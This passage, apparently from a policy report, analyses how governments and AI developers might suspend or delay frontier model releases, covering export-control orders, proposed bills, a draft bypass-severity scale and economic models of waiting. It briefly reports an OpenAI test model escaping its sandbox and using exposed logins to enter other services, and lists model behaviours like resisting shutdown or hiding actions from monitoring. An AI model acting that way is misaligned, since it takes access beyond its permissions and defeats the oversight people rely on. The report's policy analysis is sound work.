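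Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but uncertain. Export law clearly covers a model's weights, but Fable's users never receive them, because they only send questions to Anthropic's computers and get answers back. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software this way, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them to such use. Rozenshtein suggests that the government might instead treat dangerous answers as controlled technology.

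Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. One rule cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users in a short list of countries, while the order covered almost everyone who is not an American citizen or lawful resident. The Commerce Department might argue that access amounts to export because a rival can train its own model on Fable's answers, a practice called distillation. The essay replies that under the department's rules, sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

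In the week of 22 June, a start-up called Legion LegalTech sued the government over the order (Lawfare). Members of Congress had already written to the Commerce Department about what they called a significant new application of export control powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require one to (S&P Global, 2026).

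An emergency can justify skipping such a review, at least for a few days. Going 18 days without a published standard is harder to justify. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with a transparent and fair process.

### Grading a bypass

Part of the dispute was about how serious a bypass has to be before a model should come off the market. Anthropic says that perfect resistance is probably impossible for any developer today, so a rule that suspended a model after any bypass would suspend all of them. After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for grading bypasses, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer scores four things:

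1. how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools that already exist;
2. how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on;
3. how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack;
4. how easily an attacker could find out about it.

The scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers may raise it, for instance if nobody can fix the problem soon, but may not lower it. If the first score is zero, the bypass is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores.

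Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover the flaw before then would have scored highly, but the same answer from the same model would score zero today because any security scanner can find the flaw.

Amazon's bypass would probably have been rated CJS-0 on this scale, since the other models could do what it unlocked. That would have settled the argument in Anthropic's favour, which is a reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the final version. But both sides would also have known what to test. If officials had shown that Fable found flaws that GPT-5.5 missed, the first score would have risen and Anthropic would have lost its main defence.

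The draft has two gaps as a basis for suspension. It grades each bypass separately, although a model with 50 minor bypasses might be more dangerous than a model with one moderate bypass. It also does not specify a severity level at which a developer should withdraw a model. For the most severe kind of bypass, Anthropic promises only to start putting preliminary fixes in place as soon as it confirms how severe the bypass is. A regulator could go further and require, for example, that a developer take a model with a CJS-4 bypass offline until the fix works. It could let a developer repair a CJS-2 bypass while the model stays in service.

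### GPT-5.6 and the informal hold

The government delayed the next model without issuing an order. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company had not planned any restriction until the White House asked for one, according to Politico's reporting in PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default (RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)). The government approved a broad launch on 8 July, Axios reported.

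The delay lasted 12 days and disrupted less than the Fable shutdown because no customer lost a product they were already using. It also gave the partners time to find problems. But it was harder to challenge legally. OpenAI had agreed to a request, so there was no decision to appeal, no deadline and no stated test for a wider release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies can hardly refuse such requests after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted this when Trump signed the June order. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the result an "almost vibes-based system" (PYMNTS).

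The framework, which officials reportedly finished in early August, is still unpublished. Developers may know more about the government's standard than they did in June, but outsiders cannot check whether a model met it.

### The parts of a suspension order

A suspension needs a trigger, evidence, notice, a scope, a way to appeal, a time limit and a test for ending it. Members of Congress introduced two bills in July 2026 that would give officials emergency powers of this kind. The FRONTIER Act separates these powers from the ordinary duties of assessment and disclosure. The House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, deals mainly with shutdowns. The table compares the July bills with the June order.

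| Part | June 2026 order | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A reported bypass; the letter cited possible military-intelligence use | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A "covered incident" that has already happened |
| Evidence | No details in the letter, by Anthropic's account | A preliminary basis at first, then a written finding with facts and reasons | A determination by the Homeland Security Secretary |
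| Notice | A request to fix or withdraw, by the government's account; then about 90 minutes | A chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close | None required before the order |
| Scope | Access by foreign nationals, including staff | Development, release or internal use, in whole or in part | Any proportionate step, up to a full shutdown |
| Appeal | A licence application or a lawsuit | A Commerce Department hearing, then a court once the order is final | A petition within 48 hours; an appeals court within 60 days |
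| Time limit | None | 45 days at first, then renewable periods of up to 90 | None |
| Exit test | None made public | Criteria in the order, or no remaining imminent risk | None |

The two triggers would cover different cases. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials can act before anyone is hurt, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one and does not require the harm itself to be close. A model that adds 4 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a deadly attack might qualify from the day of its release, if officials considered that chance material. The same model would probably not meet the trigger in Anthropic's draft bill.

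The Kill Switch Act allows an order only after an incident, such as a model resisting a shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, or doing something its developer did not intend that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. These thresholds are much lower than FRONTIER's 50 casualties and $1 billion, but an order issued after that much harm can only prevent further harm.

Neither bill clearly fits Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had caused no incident, and minor vulnerabilities fall far short of $1 billion in damage. FRONTIER is also ambiguous about Anthropic's main defence. It covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", which suggests a rival model's abilities count in the developer's favour. But a separate exception for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than an AI model of this general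 kind.

FRONTIER's appeal process would have been too slow for the Fable shutdown, which could have started and finished without a judge or hearing officer ruling on it. A developer may ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the department then has 30 days to decide. Apart from constitutional claims, no court can review the first order until a final one replaces it, which may take 45 days. The quickest guaranteed answer would have come from applying to lift the order, because the Secretary must decide such applications within 14 days. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would get to court sooner, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the company's petition fails if the Secretary does not answer it within five days.

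The rules for ending an order also determine who bears the burden of proof. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary must show "adequate evidence" at a hearing and make a new finding for each renewal. If the evidence is still inconclusive when the period runs out, the suspension ends, whereas under conditional release the model would stay unavailable. Under the Kill Switch Act, an order with no end date could keep a model offline indefinitely, even if nobody knew whether it was dangerous.

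A law could combine the two approaches. Officials could suspend a model for a few weeks on weak evidence, because a mistaken suspension does less harm if it is short and the developer has had no time to prepare a case. A longer suspension would require a written finding of serious danger. The developer would then have to show that its safeguards had brought the risk below a limit stated in the order. FRONTIER already requires each order to describe any corrective action that would remove the danger, so it would only need to add a limit on residual risk and shift the burden of proof to the developer.

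FRONTIER would also have made the June order harder to repeat. It would be the only legal basis, even for the president, for restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could cite another reason, such as espionage, and Lutnick's letter did something similar.

### What a suspension cannot reach

Fable 5 was on the market for three days before the order. Anthropic could still withdraw it because the weights were on computers that it controlled or rented. If it had published them on 9 June, users around the world could have downloaded the model by 12 June, and shutting down Anthropic's service would not have affected their copies. A shutdown also would not stop anyone who had stolen the weights from using the model. Under FRONTIER's July text, releasing weights is the kind of change that calls for a new risk assessment (Office of Rep. Trahan), so the check comes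 before release, while it can still help.

A model can also be partly copied by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, have done this with its models. FRONTIER would extend an order to models that someone later trains largely on the suspended model's answers. However, an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. A laboratory in another country that had spent those three days collecting Fable's answers would be free to use them. Someone for whom Fable had already found software flaws would also be free to use those flaws.

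The largest gap in a rule about release is that it does not cover internal use. The OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face in July was still in testing and had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026)). Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) adds that OpenAI's models were loose on the internet for four days and used exposed logins to get into at least four other services. A ban on release would not have prevented any of this.

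The June order restricted some of Anthropic's internal use because it covered the company's foreign employees, though American staff could keep using the model. Rozenshtein points out that this might have denied access to some of the researchers who could fix the problem. An order under FRONTIER could stop all internal use or allow it only for repairs.

The Kill Switch Act is less clear. It applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such technology and offer it to others, so a laboratory that sold nothing would be exempt. It also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that its model was being tested, and the government could argue that the test ended when the model got out. The bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment, which favours the government. Congress could easily clarify the wording.

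### Stopping less than the whole model

A full shutdown is often more than the danger requires. Suppose, as before, that a model adds 4 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a deadly attack and the limit is 1 in 10,000. If 90% of the added risk comes from one function, and a filter removes 95% of that function's risk, the total falls to about 0.6 in 10,000. The model is then within the limit, and most users might never notice the filter. If only 60% of the risk comes from that function, the same filter leaves 1.7 in 10,000, and the developer has to restrict something else as well.

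Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 are designed to separate functions in this way. They are meant to block ransomware and other malware completely. They also block exploit development and penetration testing, which security professionals do every day, until the company has better ways to limit these functions to people it trusts. The filters often allow searches for flaws that other tools can already find, and they are meant to allow debugging. When they block a request, it goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so a programmer with a harmless question usually still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. This fallback makes a wide safety margin more tolerable, but it lowers the risk only if the older model can't do the dangerous task.

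Vetting users works better for functions that defenders need. Mythos 5 came back four days before the controls on Fable ended, and with fewer safeguards, because only approved American organisations could use it. But an approved user's account can be stolen, and a small group of careful partners will find fewer bypasses than the public would. Whoever chooses the partners has considerable power. The Center for American Progress imagines a government that approves one party's national committee before an election but not the other's. Publishing the criteria for approval would make such favouritism harder.

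Both bills allow such measures. An order under FRONTIER could apply to particular people, purposes or means of access, or only while a specified safeguard is missing. Under the Kill Switch Act, officials would consider a series of steps, starting with slowing a model down or disabling one ability. They could also have dependent services switch to a backup or an earlier version, which matters if a hospital or a power company relies on the model.

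These options exist only if the developer has prepared them. The June order applied only to foreign nationals, but it became a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic could not tell who they were. Checking identities in advance would have let American users keep the service, but it would have required collecting documents from a very large number of people who posed no risk. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend a single account, user or pattern of use. Preparing for that is less burdensome, and it would have been enough if the government had been willing to block the technique instead of foreign nationals.

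## What waiting costs and when it is worth it

Opponents of conditional release say that waits like those of June 2026 slow innovation and keep useful tools from people who need them. Supporters reply that a serious accident would do far more harm. Both claims can be true of the same model, so it helps to write down the harms of waiting and of an accident and compare them.

### Release now or test first

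Suppose a developer can release a finished model today, or test it first and release it only if it passes. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, L the loss from releasing a dangerous model, B the benefit of releasing a safe one, and D the part of that benefit that people lose while the test runs. The test catches a share s of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and clears a share c of safe ones (its specificity).

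Releasing now has an expected value of

(1 − p)·B − p·L.

If the developer tests first, a safe model passes with probability c and is then worth B − D. A dangerous model slips through with probability 1 − s, and a model that fails the test is worth nothing. The expected value is

(1 − p)·c·(B − D) − p·(1 − s)·L.

Testing first is therefore better when

p·s·L > (1 − p)·[(1 − c)·B + c·D].

The left side is the expected loss that the test prevents, and the right side is the expected benefit lost because the test blocks some safe models and delays the others.

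If p = 1%, L = 1,000, B = 100, D = 2 and c = 95%, the right side is 0.99 × (5 + 1.9), or 6.83. If the test catches 80% of dangerous models, the left side is 8 and testing is better than releasing at once. If it catches only 50%, the left side is 5 and releasing at once is better, even though the model is just as dangerous. The two options break even at a sensitivity of about 68%. The case for waiting therefore depends on the quality of the test as well as the size of the harm, and anyone who calls for a delay needs to explain what the developer would learn during it.

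In this example, safe models that fail the test account for 5 of the 6.9 in losses, and delay accounts for only 1.9. The formula treats a failed model as lost forever, but under conditional release the developer can fix the safeguards or challenge the result. If every wrongly blocked model were eventually released this way, at a loss of 20 instead of 100, the right side would fall to 2.87, and even the 50% test would be worth running. A quick and competent appeal can therefore do more than a shorter test to make testing worthwhile, as long as repeated attempts don't also let dangerous models through.

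A D of 2 would fit a one-week test of a model that provides benefits evenly for a year before something better replaces it. With these numbers, the 80% test is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 12 days. If L were 10,000, it would be worthwhile even if it took nine months.

The developer can also shelve the model, an option the inequality leaves out. With the 80% test and the original values, releasing at once is best if p is below about 0.9%, and testing is best if p is between that and about 32%. Above 32%, the model is so likely to be dangerous that the developer should hold it back even if it passes, and wait for a better test.

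### Harm that nobody can undo

Some people treat L, the loss from an AI catastrophe, as infinite. Any test with some chance of catching a dangerous model is then better than releasing now, however long the test takes. But a model that passes still has some chance of being dangerous, so releasing it would also have an infinite expected loss. By this reasoning, no model could ever be released, much as under the strong precautionary principle. And if withholding the model could also lead to an infinite loss, the reasoning gives no way to choose between the two. Treating L as very large but finite avoids both problems and still justifies a long wait when the test is good.

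Irreversibility matters even when the loss is modest. The standard argument comes from *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets it out in a simple form. A community can develop a piece of land now, or wait until it knows whether developing is a good idea. Once it develops the land, it cannot reverse the decision.

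Suppose that developing now brings a gain of 5 in the first period. In the second period, the development will turn out either to bring 60 or to cost 40, with equal probability. The community expects 5 + 10 = 15 from developing now. If it waits, it can develop only in the good case, and it expects half of 60, or 30. Waiting is better by 15, even though developing looked profitable and the community has no particular dislike of risk. In general, the value of learning before committing is

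E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve]),

where E means the expected value. Here that is 30 − 10 = 20. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes this value of learning from the net value of waiting, which is 15 here because the community gives up the first period's gain of 5.

Fisher stresses that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. A community that waited and learned nothing would lose the 5 and expect 10 instead of 15.

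A developer cannot take back a model's weights once they are published, but it can more easily stop offering the model through a service. Waiting is therefore worth more before publishing the weights, and a developer could use a period of hosted access to learn whether publishing them is wise. But waiting can also have permanent costs. The OECD notes that both the benefits and the costs of a policy may be irreversible. For example, if criminals shut down a hospital through a flaw that the unreleased model would have found, the hospital cannot recover the weeks it lost.

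### How people learn about the danger

Economists have built several models of when to adopt AI, and much of their disagreement comes from different assumptions about learning.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may cause a disaster. If the disaster comes, some sectors cannot switch back. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and to speed up as years without a disaster make society more confident that the technology is safe.

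In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology will cause a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. If it did, half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it and would suffer damage of one to five times their output. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is still to come falls to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. The faster-growing technology takes longer to adopt because the potential damage grows with its abilities, and because a short delay matters less when most of the gains lie far in the future.

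Acemoglu and Lensman chose the parameters behind the 40-year figure for illustration, and their result describes how use of a technology spreads across the economy, starting early in the safest uses. It does not imply that a regulator should hold back a model for 40 years. They also assume that society learns at the same speed however few sectors use the technology, so in their analysis a cautious society loses no information by limiting its use.

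In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) assumes the opposite, that regulators learn about harms from real use. This generally favours faster adoption, especially when society can reverse it. The assumption is plausible for errors, addiction or fraud, which show up quickly among millions of users, but much less plausible for a rare biological attack, where the first evidence of harm might be the attack itself.

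Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) take a position between these two. The first version of their paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), concluded that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough to reach the best outcome. The revised version recommends combining the two. When uncertainty about the harm is low, the regulator allows full release at once. When uncertainty is high, the regulator limits the model to a sample of users, then approves or withdraws it based on the results.

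The argument also explains why a tax or a liability rule might not work as well as a limit on how many people may use an AI model. Developers in the theoretical model are more optimistic than the rest of society. A developer who thinks an accident is very unlikely expects to pay very little, so the threat of paying changes its behaviour too little. The limit works whatever the developer believes.

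The recommendation fits harms that grow with the number of users, as the model assumes they do. A test on 1% of the population then causes about 1% of the damage. But a single user can carry out an attack, and having few other users does not reduce the damage from it. The model also assumes that the developer can withdraw the product after releasing it. When release is irreversible, Guerreiro and colleagues' rule is to allow it if the expected benefits exceed the expected harms. That version of their model has no second period in which to use what a test reveals, so it leaves out the value of testing an AI model in a laboratory before release.

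*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), which models the pace of development instead of release, shows how much the value of waiting depends on what researchers do with the time. In one scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A laboratory that first put all its computing power into safety research, then resumed development, would cut the risk to 8%. Customers would lose all the value they would have had from AI services in the first two years, and 13% of the value over five years. The inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. The percentages are less useful than Gan's point that the same limit on danger causes little delay if safety research is productive and can cause years of delay if it is not.

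### Growth against survival

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) weighs the wealth AI could create against the risk of extinction. It supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year and that each year of using it carries a fixed chance of ending humanity. Americans appear to value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, so a 1% chance of extinction is as bad for them as losing 6% of their consumption. That is less than the 10% they gain, so they should go ahead. If the chance is 2%, the loss rises to 12%, and they should stop at once.

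With the 1% risk, they should continue until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption. How long that takes depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls as they get richer. If it falls slowly, the best choice in the model is to continue for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it falls faster, at a rate many economists consider more realistic, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%.

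The prospect of longer lives justifies taking more risk than the prospect of more money does. In a second version, AI poses a single, immediate risk of extinction, and the largest risk worth taking is 4.9%. If AI would also halve the ordinary death rate, that limit rises to 29%, because people would be exchanging one risk of death for another.

Jones says the yearly risks of 1% and 2% are "completely made up" and that the purpose is to show which assumptions matter. The model also leaves out the choice this section began with, because society cannot spend money to make the AI safer, though Jones notes that it may be best to delay until the risk is lower. Jones (2025) includes such spending in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* and finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the scenarios considered, even with no weight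 on future generations. In the United States, 1% of GDP is about $300 billion a year.

### Who is kept waiting

The delay cost D includes the protection that defenders would have gained from the model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that withholding a model delays only people who cannot get something similar elsewhere. In the paper's baseline, well-funded attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average, and ordinary defenders after about 1.43 years. After a year of withholding, 39% of those attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack a substitute, so releasing the model then would help a larger share of the defenders.

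But casual attackers have few substitutes, so a public release gives them almost the full benefit of the model. Commey compares four policies: controlled access, a head start for defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Each is best under some of the assumptions. The rates are also assumptions, so a developer using the argument would have to estimate them for its own model.

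Giving defenders a head start with a new model could prevent some attacks. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a race in which an attacker needs only to find a flaw and write an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, build and test a patch, ship it and wait for users to install it. Giving both sides a better model speeds up both, but in the simulation it led to more attacks and hardly helped the defender. Giving it to the defender first reduced attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 per week.

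The simulation's recommended head start for Anthropic's Mythos Preview was 168 days, but that figure depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls to 84 days if there is one software flaw to fix instead of two. Landolt and colleagues chose the cost of delay from a range in which the answer would not be trivial, and they estimated the models' abilities by asking five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1.

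There is better evidence that early access is useful. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the public could use the model, about ten times as many as with the model's predecessor. A total hold would have delayed those fixes. But they did not require a public release, so the example counts against keeping a model entirely in-house and much less against releasing it in stages.

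### What happened to new drugs

The longest record of an approval rule comes from US medicines. Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) examined the 1962 law that required drug companies to prove that their products work. About 40 new drugs a year reached the market in the decade before the law, compared with about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman attributed the drop to the law and found little sign that it had kept many useless drugs off the market. He estimated that the net harm to consumers was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

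Later work confirmed part of this. William Wardell (1973) found that Britain, which had looser rules, introduced more of the new drugs first. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, used Britain as a comparison to separate the effect of the American law from other causes. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but they also fell about threefold in Britain. So the law probably raised the cost of a new drug substantially, but part of the decline Peltzman blamed on it was happening anyway.

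Counting drugs also gives a breakthrough the same weight as a minor variation. Dranove and Meltzer (1994) found in *Do Important Drugs Reach the Market Sooner?* that more important drugs got through development and approval faster, so the average delay overstates what patients lost.

Evidence on speeding up the process gives more support to the critics of delay. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and reviews became much quicker. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs companies later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000. But the fees came with deadlines, and *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely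 to run into safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed the data. Hiring more reviewers therefore seems a better way to shorten a wait than setting a deadline alone.

Medical devices provide a cleaner comparison, because the FDA has relaxed its rules for some types and not others. Parker Rogers (2022) found in *Regulating the Innovators* that innovation then increased for the affected types, particularly among small firms, without a measurable rise in deaths or serious injuries. Injuries fell for some types, perhaps because companies that could no longer cite FDA approval in their defense worried more about lawsuits. The FDA presumably chose devices it already considered fairly safe, so the result is weak evidence about dropping approval requirements for dangerous ones.

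This record partly supports the innovation objection, since an approval rule can reduce the number of new products and hurt small firms most. But the effect is unlikely to be the same size for AI. The 1962 law added a requirement to prove that a drug works, which takes long trials on patients, whereas conditional release requires developers to show only that the remaining risk is acceptable. Drug development also takes about a decade, while most tests of AI models take days or weeks. However, a drug stays useful for decades and a model may be obsolete within a year, so each week of delay uses up a larger share of the model's useful life.

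The comparison with drugs also understates the harm that approving AI models before release might prevent. A bad drug stops killing people soon after it is withdrawn, and fifty years of drug data include nothing like an attack with a thousand victims.

### Compliance costs and the June shutdown

Most estimates of what AI rules cost are forecasts. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission expected a supplier to spend €6,000 to €7,000 making a typical high-risk system comply, and another €3,000 to €7,500 having it checked. It assumed such a system costs about €170,000 to develop. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, predicted that year that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%.

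Laurer, Renda and Yeung had worked on the study behind the Commission's figures. In *Clarifying the Costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), they replied that the think tank had misused those figures. The study's highest estimate, an extra 17% on the cost of a system, applied only to high-risk systems at companies with no existing quality controls. If a tenth of systems are high-risk, an extra 17% on those comes to 1.7% of all spending on AI. Nobody can check either forecast yet, because the duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027.

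Those figures concern products such as recruitment software. For the most capable models, the US Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that a proposed reporting rule would take the affected companies about 5,000 hours a year in total. At $200 an hour, that is $1 million, which is trivial for companies of this size. But the rule, which never took effect, would have required only reports. Running large human trials, or paying independent evaluators to repeat a company's tests, would cost far more.

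None of these estimates includes the cost of delay, which is probably the largest. Suppose a company has revenue of $30 billion a year and a new model would raise that by a tenth. Each week of delay then costs the company about $58 million in revenue. Its customers could lose more or less than that, since some value the new model at more than its price and most can keep using the previous one.

The June shutdown did a different kind of harm, because customers lost a product they already had. During the shutdown, Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) reported that it could undermine the government's programme to sell American AI abroad. An unnamed industry source said that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American models. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the government's willingness to remove models "arbitrarily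 and abruptly" showed that the programme's strategy no longer mattered to its decision-makers. The White House replied that it was balancing innovation and national security, and one lobbyist thought the episode might be a one-off.

These were predictions, mostly from people who represent technology companies, and Axios gave no figures for lost sales. The reasoning is plausible, though, because a foreign bank that might lose its AI supplier on a Friday evening has to pay for a backup, even if a second shutdown never comes. A scheduled test before release would mostly avoid that cost, which comes from the shutdown being unexpected.

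### The price of an accident

L should also include the cost of an accident to the industry, which can be large. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Regulators grounded the aircraft around the world, for 20 months in the United States. The crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion, far more than a better review of the one faulty flight-control system would have cost.

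Sometimes an accident at one company harms others that did nothing wrong. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American regulators did not approve the construction of another reactor until 2012. High costs and weak demand were also reasons, and had already led utilities to cancel many orders. But the accident brought stricter rules for every operator, including those with good safety records.

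Each developer has too little reason to test, even if only the industry's losses are counted. Suppose five AI companies each earn $30 billion a year, and an accident at one of them leads governments to shut down all five for a year. The industry loses $150 billion, but the company that caused the accident loses only $30 billion. If it considers only its own losses when deciding how long to test, it leaves out four fifths of the harm to the industry, as well as the harm to the victims.

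Shutting down a technology after an accident can also cause harm. Japan closed all its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima disaster of 2011, and electricity prices rose. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated that more people died from cold because they cut back on heating than died from the accident itself. Critics of precaution reasonably cite this as a warning against stopping a useful technology. It is also a reason to test before release, because a government that acts after a disaster is likely to stop far more than the one product that failed, and for much longer than a test would have taken.

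## Whether to wait when rivals do not

A developer that holds back a dangerous model protects people only from that model. If a rival releases an equally capable one with weaker safeguards, attackers will use the rival's, and the careful developer will have lost sales without removing much risk. It may also lose influence, because customers, researchers and governments pay most attention to the leading companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes this argument, warning that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". By the same reasoning, an American rule on release would mainly help Chinese developers.

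How much force this has depends on how soon the rivals would catch up, and on whether they would have gone ahead anyway.

### What happened to Anthropic's promise

Anthropic first promised in September 2023 to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures, according to the original wording quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk "below acceptable levels". This commitment extended conditional release to training. A footnote allowed an exception if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards.

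Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the promise. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the company did not lower any of its existing safeguards, but describes GovAI's first reaction as "rather negative". Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now consider any company's safety commitments worthless.

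Anthropic concedes in the current policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the promise before competition had tested it. Changing a promise openly and early is better than breaking it under pressure, but rivals and regulators cannot rely much on a promise that a company withdraws when keeping it starts to look like a competitive disadvantage.

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and on 2 December Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version. It contains two promises to delay, both concerning "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that dramatically accelerate AI progress.

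The first promise applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its protection is at least as good as theirs.

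Neither promise covers the case in the objection, where rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but it has no duty to do so. The first promise also lasts only as long as the lead. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead and needs five months to make a model safe. The policy requires it to wait for about three months, then lets it go ahead with the work unfinished.

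This may already matter. Anthropic said in November that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that nobody else is close.

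For models that could help people make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones, whatever its rivals do. It expects these protections to meet the standard it recommends for the whole industry, but does not guarantee that they will.

### Exceptions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not release a model that reaches "High" until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also sufficiently minimize the risks during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and management makes the final decision (The Decoder).

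The framework also has a clause about competitors, which drew criticism at the time (Fortune (2025)). If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may change its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the change to its requirements, and find that this change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to stay more protective than the other developer.

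OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's policy in one respect, because the rival must already have released something. But its condition about overall risk is easiest to meet when it is most needed, because once attackers can use a badly protected model, weakening the safeguards on a second one adds little risk. Suppose the rival's filters stop half of all harmful requests and OpenAI's stop 99%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. A third company with the same clause could then point to both of them to justify weakening its own safeguards. None of the three would fall below 50%, but all would end up closer to 50% than to 99%.

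OpenAI may since have changed the clause. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. A less careful competitor would avoid that overhead. OpenAI nevertheless applied the stricter of its two thresholds soon afterwards. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, designated Astra the company's first Critical model, with stronger safeguards required.

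In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind also recommends some of its measures to the whole industry and says that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them too. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation, according to Semafor.
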